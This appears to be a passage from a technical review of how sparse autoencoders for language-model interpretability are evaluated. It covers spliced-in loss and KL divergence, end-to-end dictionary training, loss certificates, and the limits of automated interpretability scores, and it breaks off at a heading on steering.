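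One prediction does come from superposition itself. A network that stores overlapping features has to cope with interference, so it may suppress small amounts of noise. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had found a flat region around real activations in GPT-2, where small changes have little effect on the final layer; beyond it, the effect rises sharply. Random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations lack this flat region. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether sums of SAE latents have it.

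They built artificial activations by replacing each active latent of a real activation with another that fires about equally often. Moving a real activation towards one of these had its sharpest effect after 49.6 steps on average, compared with 41.1 steps towards another real activation and 52.5 steps towards a random point. When they also preserved the angles between each latent and the strongest one, the average fell to 43.5 steps, close to that for real activations. But neither kind of artificial activation had the flat region that surrounds real ones, and SAE reconstruction error explained very little of this difference. A real activation is therefore more than a few latents picked independently, and a list of sparse directions leaves out structure that the network responds to. This doesn't contradict superposition, which allows features to occur in patterns.

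### When the reconstruction predicts better than the original

Loss recovered can exceed 100%, because nothing in its formula caps it. Zeng and colleagues report an SAE whose reconstructions lower the network's loss. Their method, ScopeSAE, differs from an ordinary SAE in choosing a layer separately for each token. At each candidate layer, it computes the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise that probability fastest. The product of this gradient and the activation estimates how much the layer contributes to the prediction. The method picks the layer with the highest estimate for each token and trains one TopK SAE on the selected activations. The splice replaces the activation with its reconstruction at the chosen layer only.

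On the 1B-parameter Llama model, with 64 active latents, they compared it with a TopK SAE trained on one layer:

| Measure | ScopeSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cross-entropy | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| KL divergence from the original | 495 | 109 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The KL values appear to be totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 per token. ScopeSAE recovers 103% of the cross-entropy loss, more than a perfect reconstruction would, but it is clearly worse than TopK by the other two measures.

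The measures can disagree in this way only because the network's predictions are imperfect. If the next token really were drawn from the untouched network's probabilities p, the average rise in loss would be

Σ pᵢ(ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ)

This is exactly the KL divergence, which is never negative. On human text, a change can move the predictions closer to what people write and further from the network's original predictions. The SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so apart from the choice of layer it can't add information about the next token. The gain has to come from the network making better use of the information it already had.

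Zeng and colleagues believe that ScopeSAE filters out parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. The part the SAE leaves out is almost perpendicular to the gradient, more so than a random vector would be. To test whether removing this part causes the improvement, they split it into components along and perpendicular to the gradient, and added each back separately. Restoring the perpendicular component raised the loss by 0.33, and restoring the component along the gradient lowered it by 0.11.

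This test is weaker than it looks. The reported angles imply that on a typical token, the perpendicular piece holds more than 99.9% of the missing part's squared length. Adding it back therefore nearly restores the original activation, which had a higher loss to begin with, so any explanation of the improvement would predict the same result. Because the piece is perpendicular to the gradient, small changes along it should also have no effect on that token's loss. The effect of 0.33 must therefore come from changes too large for the gradient to describe or from effects on later tokens, neither of which the gradient can explain.

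In another test, they adjusted the decoder to bring the spliced network's predictions closer to the original network's. KL fell from 495 to 98, but the change in loss went from −0.20, an improvement, to +0.07. They conclude that the improvement depends on decoder directions aligned with the prediction. But training on KL penalises every departure from the original predictions, including helpful ones, so it would have removed the improvement whatever its cause.

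Other controls are more informative. ScopeSAE uses the true next token to choose the layer, so the choice might leak the answer. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the network's own top guess in place of the true token, and the loss still fell by about 0.21, so a leak probably doesn't explain the improvement. They also chose layers the same way for SAEs trained separately on each layer, and the loss rose by 0.08. Choosing the layer is therefore not enough to lower the loss, and training the SAE on the chosen activations also matters.

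It is less clear that those activations have to be the ones most relevant to the prediction. A different method of measuring relevance also spread its choices over all nine candidate layers, and the loss fell by 0.12. Two methods that chose layer 3 almost every time raised the loss by about 0.11. Training the SAE on a mixture of layers might be enough by itself to lower the loss. Choosing each token's layer at random would test this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report that control.

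A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the spliced network is more confident. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the original network's top guess was right, and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. For example, a network choosing between two tokens might give its top guess a probability of 60% when that guess is right 75% of the time. Raising the probability to 75% lowers the average loss from 0.61 to 0.56 and produces a KL divergence of 0.05. The loss falls where the top guess was right and rises where it was wrong, even though nothing has been filtered out. ScopeSAE's results have the same signs, although the proportions differ. All the models in the study had been tuned to follow instructions but were tested on ordinary web text, where their confidence may have been off. Rescaling the original network's confidence by a single factor and comparing the losses would show how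 much of the improvement comes from the change in confidence.

The effect looks robust, since the loss fell on all four models tested, from two families, and with two collections of training text. On the smallest model it fell by 1.15, for a score of 133%. But a dictionary that changes the network's predictions this much describes the network less accurately, even if the changes improve the predictions. KL is the safer measure for studying which features a network represents, because an SAE can't improve its KL by correcting the network's mistakes.

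### A bound in place of a single average

Averages also hide differences between inputs. In Gurnee's experiment, many individual reconstructions were about as harmful as a random change, while others were far worse. If an SAE raised the loss on half of all texts and lowered it by the same amount on the other half, ΔCE would be zero.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the average with a statistical guarantee, or certificate. They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every latent that is among the most active on any of them. Then they measure three quantities on separate texts: the loss of the spliced network when it may use only the collected latents, the average gap between the original and spliced losses, and the share η of texts that need a latent outside the collection. With high probability,

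original loss ≤ spliced loss + gap + Δ × η + sampling error

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction keeps Δ finite. The sampling error shrinks as the number of texts grows.

The gap is more useful than ΔCE because it averages the absolute difference in loss on each text, so an improvement on one text can't cancel a deterioration on another. In the example where half the texts get better and half get worse, ΔCE is zero but the gap is not. Cancellation can still occur within a text, because each text's loss is already an average over its tokens. For example, ScopeSAE's better results on correctly guessed tokens would partly cancel its worse results on the others.

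Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly, and they obtained such certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify. The SAEs at those layers reconstructed the activations better, and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. GPT-2 showed little difference between layers.

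Uniform guessing is a lenient standard, much like zero ablation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it gives a loss of 17 bits per token. Suppose an SAE doubles a network's loss from 3 bits to 6 on every text. The gap is then 3 bits, and the bound is 9 bits plus a sampling error of roughly 1 bit for 10,000 texts. This SAE would pass easily while ruining the network's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the original network directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, and they intend the certificate to test whether the SAE preserves enough predictive information. For that purpose, the size of the gap is more useful than a passing certificate.

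The guarantee also covers average loss over the population of texts, so the reconstruction can still be poor on a particular input. Someone who wants to explain one prediction with an SAE can check it by splicing in the reconstruction and computing the KL divergence for that prediction.

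## Dictionaries trained to preserve the network's output

Researchers usually train an SAE to reconstruct activations and then measure how it affects the network's predictions. They can also train it directly to preserve those predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* because they suspected that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the text than about how the network computes. An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by capturing variation that hardly affects predictions, or by splitting latents more finely than the network needs.

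### Three training objectives

Braun and colleagues compare three objectives, all of which include the L1 penalty φ‖z‖₁ and leave the network's own weights fixed. In the formulas below, the SAE sits at layer l of a network with L layers, hₖ is the original activation at layer k, and ĥₖ is the activation at layer k when the SAE's reconstruction replaces hₗ.

The local objective is the ordinary one:

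L_local = ‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖² + φ‖z‖₁

The end-to-end objective replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the spliced network's:

L_e2e = KL + φ‖z‖₁

This formula doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation, so the SAE could produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂), the output depends only on their sum, and h₂ is zero on all real text, so every activation has the form (s, 0). A latent along (1, 0) needs an activation of s to give the right output. A latent along (1, 1)/√2 needs only s/√2, because its reconstruction is then (s/2, s/2), which sums to s. The KL divergence is zero in both cases, but the diagonal latent has a 29% lower L1 penalty. Training would favour it, even though half of its signal passes through the second ReLU, which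 real text never activates.

To discourage such detours, the third objective adds the reconstruction error at every later layer:

L_e2e+ds = KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ‖hₖ − ĥₖ‖², summed over k from l + 1 to L − 1

In the example, the next layer's activations would be (s/2, s/2) instead of (s, 0), so this objective penalises the diagonal latent. It has no reconstruction term at layer l, so the SAE has some freedom to drop what later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may also reward latents that matter less to the output. This seems likely in the residual stream, because it carries each activation into later layers. Dictionaries trained this way are called downstream dictionaries below.

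### GPT-2 small at equal loss

The main experiment uses the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents, or 60 per dimension, and Braun and colleagues trained it on about 400 million tokens of web text. They varied the sparsity penalty and picked three dictionaries with similar effects on the network's cross-entropy loss, which is 3.139 without an SAE. They count a latent as live if it fires at least once on 500,000 tokens.

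| Training objective | Rise in cross-entropy | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end plus later layers (downstream) | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

For a similar rise in loss, the local dictionary used at least roughly twice as many latents per token as either kind of end-to-end dictionary. When all three used the same number of latents per token (an L0 between 50 and 300), both end-to-end kinds raised the loss by less than 45% of the amount the local one did. Training the local dictionary on twice as much text or giving it 76,800 latents made no noticeable difference. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results.

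The purely end-to-end dictionary reconstructed activations much less accurately than the local one. When its output was inserted at layer 6, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the local dictionary. The downstream dictionary was nearly as accurate as the local one in the later layers, but not at layer 6 itself.

Some of this error is harmless because GPT-2 rescales each activation before using it, so an activation that is too short can still produce nearly the right output. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the local reconstructions had 92% of the original length on average, the downstream ones 56% and the purely end-to-end ones 31%. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end dictionaries explained much more variance, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

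They also trained each kind of dictionary again with a different random seed. The two local dictionaries learned similar directions, as did the two downstream ones, but the two purely end-to-end dictionaries learned quite different directions. L0 and the loss hardly depended on the seed, so neither would have revealed this difference.

Braun and colleagues compared the interpretability of the downstream and local dictionaries using automated scores for about 200 latents from each. With L0 matched, the average scores were indistinguishable at all three layers. With the loss matched, the downstream latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. This advantage may come from sparsity alone, because the downstream dictionaries had about half the L0 at equal loss, and sparser dictionaries often have more interpretable latents. The published comparison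 leaves out the purely end-to-end dictionary, whose latents are the most likely to have lost their connection to the original activations.

### Wasted latents or a different computation

The local dictionary uses latents for structure that barely affects the network's output. Braun and colleagues found a clear case at layer 10, in a cluster with 593 latents from the local dictionary and only 2 from the downstream one. These latents all point away from the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The downstream dictionary reconstructed that component poorly except on the first token. When Braun and colleagues replaced the component on all later tokens with its value from another text, the network's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components.

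This test is convincing because it changes the network's activations directly and uses neither dictionary. However, the local dictionary at layer 10 had about 8,000 more live latents than the downstream one, and the cluster tested here accounts for only about 7% of that difference.

Judging by the individual latents, training on the output reduces splitting in some places and seems to increase it in others. At layer 6, the local dictionary had separate latents for "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the downstream dictionary had latents that fired on "by" in many contexts. But another cluster, which mostly responds to the marker between documents, had 48 downstream latents and only 2 local ones.

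The purely end-to-end dictionary fails when judged by reconstruction, and its low L0 may partly come from detours like the one through h₂. Dictionaries trained from different seeds also disagree, which shows that many sets of directions produce nearly the same output. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't establish that a dictionary's latents are true features.

Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along single latent directions, including some from these dictionaries. They expected latents trained on the output to have the largest effects, but among dictionaries with an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end latents had the smallest effect. Local latents also had more effect than downstream ones when the change was small. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end training spreads the latents more evenly over all directions, including many that the network is less sensitive to.

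The test may understate these latents' effects inside their own reconstructions. Those reconstructions are about a third of the normal length, so GPT-2's rescaling makes each latent's contribution about three times as large as it would be in an activation of normal length. But if the latents have strong effects only in unusually short activations, that is also a reason to doubt that they describe the original computation.

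The downstream dictionary gives better evidence that local dictionaries contain unnecessary latents. It had about half the L0 of the local dictionary, a slightly smaller rise in loss, and directions that were stable across seeds. It also left the activations in later layers nearly as accurate as the local dictionary did, which makes a detour a less likely explanation for its lower L0.

### Every count exceeds 768

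If each live latent were a feature, layer 6 would have 26,000, 22,000 or 15,000 features, depending on the training objective. A local dictionary has more live latents than a purely end-to-end one when their losses are matched, but fewer (21,000 compared with 25,000) when their L0 is matched at about 40.

Other training choices also change the number of live latents. All three kinds of dictionary had more live latents when they started with more latents, even after the balance between L0 and loss had stopped improving. A higher learning rate reduced the number of live latents needed for the same loss. The count showed no sign of settling at a fixed number of features.

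The counts of live latents are weaker evidence for excess than they look, even though the lowest is almost 20 times the 768 dimensions. Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents, so more than 98% of them would have had to die for the count to fall below 768. None of the objectives penalises the number of live latents. The L1 penalty applies to the latents active on each token, so training can use thousands of specialised latents without a penalty for the extra width. A latent counts as live if it fires just once in 500,000 tokens.

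Wider dictionaries achieved a better balance between L0 and loss, up to a width of about 60 times the number of dimensions. This result is more informative than the count itself, because widening the dictionary could have made no difference. But it doesn't distinguish superposition from rival explanations, because a wider dictionary could also improve the balance for a network with fewer features than dimensions, as in Smith's example of coloured shapes.

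Latents in the purely end-to-end dictionary were less clustered than those in the local one. Their cosine similarity with their nearest neighbours was 0.17 lower on average, so near-duplicates probably inflate the end-to-end count less. But random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so low similarity doesn't show that the latents are features. The counts are only weak evidence of excess, because the researcher chose the width of 46,080 in advance.

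### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had used the spliced-in loss to judge SAEs trained on a different objective, but end-to-end training optimises almost the same quantity. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and that it is therefore right to optimise measures of that performance directly.

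This is a good reply if the aim is to account for the output with as few latents as possible, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to find true features, because the KL divergence is then only a proxy. Training on a score makes a good score more likely whether or not the SAE has found the features, so a good score is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. The results for the purely end-to-end dictionaries are consistent with this concern, since they did well on the loss but badly on reconstructing later layers' activations and on agreement between seeds, which they were not trained on.

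Ordinary SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, so the spliced-in loss is a more independent check of them, and the local dictionary did fairly well on it. The downstream dictionary is trained on both the output and the later activations, so its agreement between seeds and its interpretability scores are the more independent checks. Both dictionaries' directions were stable across seeds, and the downstream dictionary's latents were at least as interpretable as the local dictionary's.

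### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in these experiments, because every step has to run the later layers. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained most of the benefit at much lower cost. The method trains an ordinary SAE and changes the objective only for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½(MSE + α × KL), where α = MSE ÷ KL

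MSE is the reconstruction error. Resetting α on each batch makes the two terms the same size, although their raw values can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. It also keeps the total the same size as the original reconstruction error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training should still work.

The fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy. On Gemma 2 2B, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat training on both terms from the start when k was 40, 80 or 160. At k = 20 it did worse and had not fully converged. At k = 160, even ordinary training without the fine-tune matched or slightly beat the full end-to-end version.

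This suggests that the size of the advantage depends on which ordinary SAE is used for comparison. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which usually reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. That may explain part of the large gap they found, although the two studies also used different networks.

A lower loss does not necessarily mean that the SAE has learned new features. Karvonen also tried a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the SAE's weights can change. At rank 2, the decoder's directions can shift only within one shared plane, yet the adapter gave more than half the gain of the full fine-tune. A small linear correction to the finished reconstruction gave about 60% of that gain, and adding it after the full fine-tune brought little improvement. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that several methods can easily correct.

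*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to adjust the language model's weights to work with a fixed SAE. In Karvonen's comparison, adapting all the model's layers did only slightly worse than fine-tuning the SAE. The loss can therefore fall by a similar amount without any change to the SAE's latents.

The full fine-tune changes the latents' directions. Karvonen compared the weights before and after, and found that the decoder changed more than the encoder in most of the SAEs. The exception was a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents. Results on SAEBench were mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better at sparse probing and at RAVEL, which tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about, say, a city without altering others. They did worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent.

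SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had a similar loss but scored notably lower on several of these tests, including RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen suggests that they may have learned fundamentally different features. Training on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled activations might also have lowered their scores, but the ordinary SAEs in this comparison were trained on text in the same order. Karvonen also suggests that the end-to-end latents may be more faithful to the network and that the tests may favour concepts that people can easily interpret. A comparison across seeds, like the one on GPT-2, would help test this explanation, because unstable directions would count against it.

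Work from 2026 shows more directly how much the KL divergence can improve without any change in the latents' activations. Zeng and colleagues froze ScopeSAE's encoder during the fine-tuning that cut its KL divergence by about 80%, so each latent fired on the same tokens and with the same strength as before. Descriptions of the latents based on the texts where they fire would therefore stay the same too.

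### What an average leaves out

A low average KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the network keeps a particular ability. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) found this with a different training target. The method fits one set of linear probes to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then penalises differences between their predictions. It aims to preserve whatever a linear probe could read from the activation, whether or not the network uses it. Deshpande writes that training on the KL divergence instead preserves "one realized downstream computation".

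Reconstruction error and L0 don't determine which of these readouts a dictionary preserves. Deshpande reconstructs the same two-dimensional data in two ways, with equal error and one active latent per input in both. One reconstruction damages only the readout of the first coordinate, and the other damages only the readout of the second.

In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, the new objective reduced the error in linear readouts by about 11%, with practically the same reconstruction error. On web text, the KL divergence was also 1 to 3% lower than with the ordinary SAEs. Deshpande also tested the spliced network on indirect object identification, a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. But here accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs in all three pairs.

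Deshpande's result shows that the average KL divergence can improve while a specific ability gets worse. It doesn't show that end-to-end training harms this task, because Deshpande did not train on the KL divergence. Directions that matter only on rare inputs have little effect on an average over web text, so a dictionary trained to minimise that average could omit true features of this kind and still score well.

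## Automated interpretability scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict where that latent is active. The score depends on the latents themselves, whereas the spliced-in loss depends only on the reconstruction. Researchers often treat a high score as a sign that the latent is one of the network's own features, and a large dictionary of such latents as evidence for superposition.

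### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Applied to a latent, it has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the latent fires, and how strongly.
2. Show a language model some of the texts on which it fires and ask for a short description.
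3. Give the description and some further texts to a scorer, usually also a language model, which predicts where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In simulation scoring, the original version, the scorer predicts an activation s for every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

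Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all test tokens. If a latent fires on one token of a ten-token text, and the scorer predicts equal activity on that token and one other, the correlation is 0.67. Most latents fire so rarely that a small random sample of text would contain hardly any activations, so the test usually mixes random texts with texts on which the latent fires very strongly.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions that cost at most a fifth as much. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. A description that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on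 detection. When people rated how well 81 descriptions matched the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

SAEBench uses a form of detection in which the scorer judges 14 passages for each of 1,000 latents: the two with the strongest activations, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random. Karvonen and colleagues report the share of correct answers. Since most latents rarely fire on random text, a scorer that always answered "no" would get about 10 of the 14 right, or 71%. A scorer using a description that fits only the two strongest passages would get about 12 right, or 86%.

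### Dictionary latents compared with neurons

Most neurons score poorly on these tests. OpenAI reports in its summary of the 2023 work that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. If neurons are hard to describe because they mix features, and an SAE separates those features, the SAE's latents should be easier to describe.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, using an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions. GPT-4 wrote each description from five text fragments with strong activations, and GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on five more such fragments and five random ones. They scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, the principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which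 looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

In the early layers, the latents scored far higher on average than any alternative. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The latents' scores were often modest. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the latent that scored 0.55 as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object". Scores dropped when the test used only random fragments, but the latents stayed ahead, mainly in the early layers.

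Cunningham and colleagues concluded that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models" with this method. The experiment could have come out the other way, so it is evidence that an SAE finds more describable directions than the alternatives do. It is much weaker evidence about whether features outnumber dimensions, because rotated perpendicular features could give the same result.

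An appendix to the same paper gives evidence for this worry. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as the larger ones, so the advantage over the alternatives didn't depend on having extra directions. The authors correctly point out that a larger dictionary explains more of the variance with equally describable latents, but it could do this by splitting features. In the MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons, many latents were easier to describe than neurons. Yet in some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of them fired often enough to score.

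Part of SAE latents' advantage over neurons comes from sparsity. Paulo and colleagues found that counting only the most active neurons on each token made neurons easier to describe, though SAE latents still scored significantly higher.

A dictionary with a good interpretability score can also have a poor spliced-in loss. When Cunningham and colleagues inserted their reconstruction at layer 2, the network's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40. The loss therefore rose by 0.47, more than Zeng and colleagues measured with any ordinary TopK SAE in a small Llama model.

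### From a describable latent to a feature of the network

The usual argument from a high score runs as follows:

1. A short description predicts where the latent fires.
2. The latent therefore tracks some property of the text.
3. The network therefore represents that property as a direction and uses it.

The move from 2 to 3 needs the further premise that an SAE would rarely produce describable latents unless their directions were the network's own. This premise isn't obvious, because text is full of describable regularities, such as topics, names and particular words, and activations carry information about the text. An SAE could sort activations into groups that people recognise even if later layers never use those groups. If SAEs trained on random networks also get high scores, the premise is doubtful.

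Neurons don't raise quite the same difficulty, because a neuron is part of the network whether or not anyone can describe it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) draw this contrast in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* and call SAE latents "learned approximations" of the network.

Even for a neuron, predicting where it fires doesn't reveal what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or be part of a sentence counter, and a description of the texts it fires on would be the same in both cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

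To test whether the network uses a particular latent, researchers have to change the latent and observe the output. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a latent that fires on some apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the network less likely to predict "s" next, as expected if the network uses this direction to complete words like "let's". They picked this latent by hand, so the result doesn't show how many describable latents have similarly sensible effects.

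### What a balanced test conceals

Suppose a scorer uses a latent's description to predict which tokens the latent fires on. It predicts firing on 90% of the tokens where the latent fires and on 10% of those where it doesn't. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 90%. But if the latent fires on 1% of all tokens, it fires on 100 out of 10,000. The scorer correctly picks 90 of those and wrongly picks 990 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 1,080 predicted activations, or about 8%, are right.

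The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies. The last column shows the simulation score on ordinary text, assuming the latent always fires with the same strength and the scorer predicts only "on" or "off".

| How often the latent fires | Score on a balanced test | Predicted activations that are right | Correlation on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.26 |
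| 0.01% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.03 |

The bottom row is not extreme, since Paulo and colleagues say an SAE latent fires on less than 0.01% of relevant contexts. Their tests, however, use 100 passages where the latent is active and 100 where it is not. In the 1% row, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.9% would raise the share of predicted activations that are correct from 8% to half, but would raise the balanced score only from 90% to about 95%.

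A description can be much broader than the latent and still score almost perfectly, which matters for counting features. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a test on random passages would rarely expose the mistake because few of them contain the word.

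Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that "stop" makes up 0.1% of tokens and an SAE splits it evenly between ten latents that fire in different contexts. The description "the word stop" would score about 99.95% on a balanced test for each latent, even though each fires on only a tenth of the occurrences of "stop". The scores would be the same whether the network had ten features for "stop" or the SAE had split a single feature into ten. A better test would include passages containing "stop" where the latent does not fire.

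The way researchers choose and format the test passages can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. The passages for one GPT-2 SAE are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those where the latent fires, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that doesn't use the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Over 500 latents, this rule scored 97.9% on a balanced measure of accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had taken the tests.

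Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would get 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models' scores. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, got 96.9%.

The language models probably weren't exploiting the middle-token clue. In the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each model, they rarely followed it. Chen also found good evidence that descriptions carry information. On passages cut from ordinary text at random points, one commercial model's simulations had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations of 49 latents. When Chen shuffled the descriptions between latents, the correlation dropped to 0.01. SAEBench's passages are unmarked, so they don't contain the middle-token clue either. A fuzzing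 score of 84% is still hard to interpret without knowing what a scorer could get by ignoring the description, and Chen recommends publishing both numbers.

### Latents that miss similar texts

The 8% in the example is the share of matching tokens on which the latent fires. Tian and colleagues measured a similar quantity, which they call sensitivity, for real latents. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They gave it no description of the latent, so a badly worded description could not lower the result.

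Their main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most five of the ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two. Bad luck can't explain those 23 cases, because a latent that fires on 86% of similar texts, close to the average for SAEs of this width, would almost never miss eight out of ten. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

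The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that do activate it.

The 6% probably doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They had to leave out latents that fired too rarely or needed a longer context, and those might be better or worse than the ones they kept.

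Low sensitivity is expected under absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one fires instead. It could also mean that the network distinguishes between texts that look alike to people, in which case the latent might match a true feature that is narrower than its examples suggest.

Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get wider, whereas interpretability scores on SAEBench generally rise. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million. Tian and colleagues also found the decline in all seven SAE designs they tested on smaller dictionaries, including Matryoshka, which was meant to prevent such problems. Choosing a width by interpretability score would therefore tend to favor dictionaries whose latents fail to activate on more of the texts they appear to stand for.

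### Scoring without a written description

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried to separate the two by leaving out the description. In their intruder test, the judge sees five short texts. The latent fires with similar strength on four of them, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, where it doesn't fire. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

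The authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the activations were strongest. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though it mostly gave lower scores than the human judges. A method that needs less compute, which used a small model to measure how similar the texts were, agreed much less with people (a correlation of 0.48).

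This is good evidence that most of these latents respond to something people can recognise, and that the result doesn't depend on a language model's skill at writing descriptions. The test examines only the texts, so it doesn't establish that the network uses the latents. It also can't reveal low sensitivity, because the judge sees only examples on which the latent fires and intruders from other latents' texts.

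Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that the latent fired on all five texts, but much more weakly or strongly on one of them. If a latent stood for a yes-or-no property, weak and strong examples should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found the weakest example among strong ones 51% of the time, so most of the latents can't be both on/off and limited to one meaning. It found the strongest example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, whereas a property that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, should be about equally easy to judge in both directions.

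Superposition doesn't require on/off features, so this result doesn't contradict it. Weak activations may partly reflect interference from other features, or the SAE's latents may mix several meanings that only become visible when the latents fire weakly. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A much harder test is to replace the SAE's real activations with ones that people or language models predict from the descriptions. If they could predict every latent accurately, the network should still work. Paulo and Belrose describe their earlier attempt at this as mostly unsuccessful. Descriptions that are good enough to pick an intruder out of five texts may still be far too vague to give later layers the information they need.

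### Whether describable latents are useful for steering

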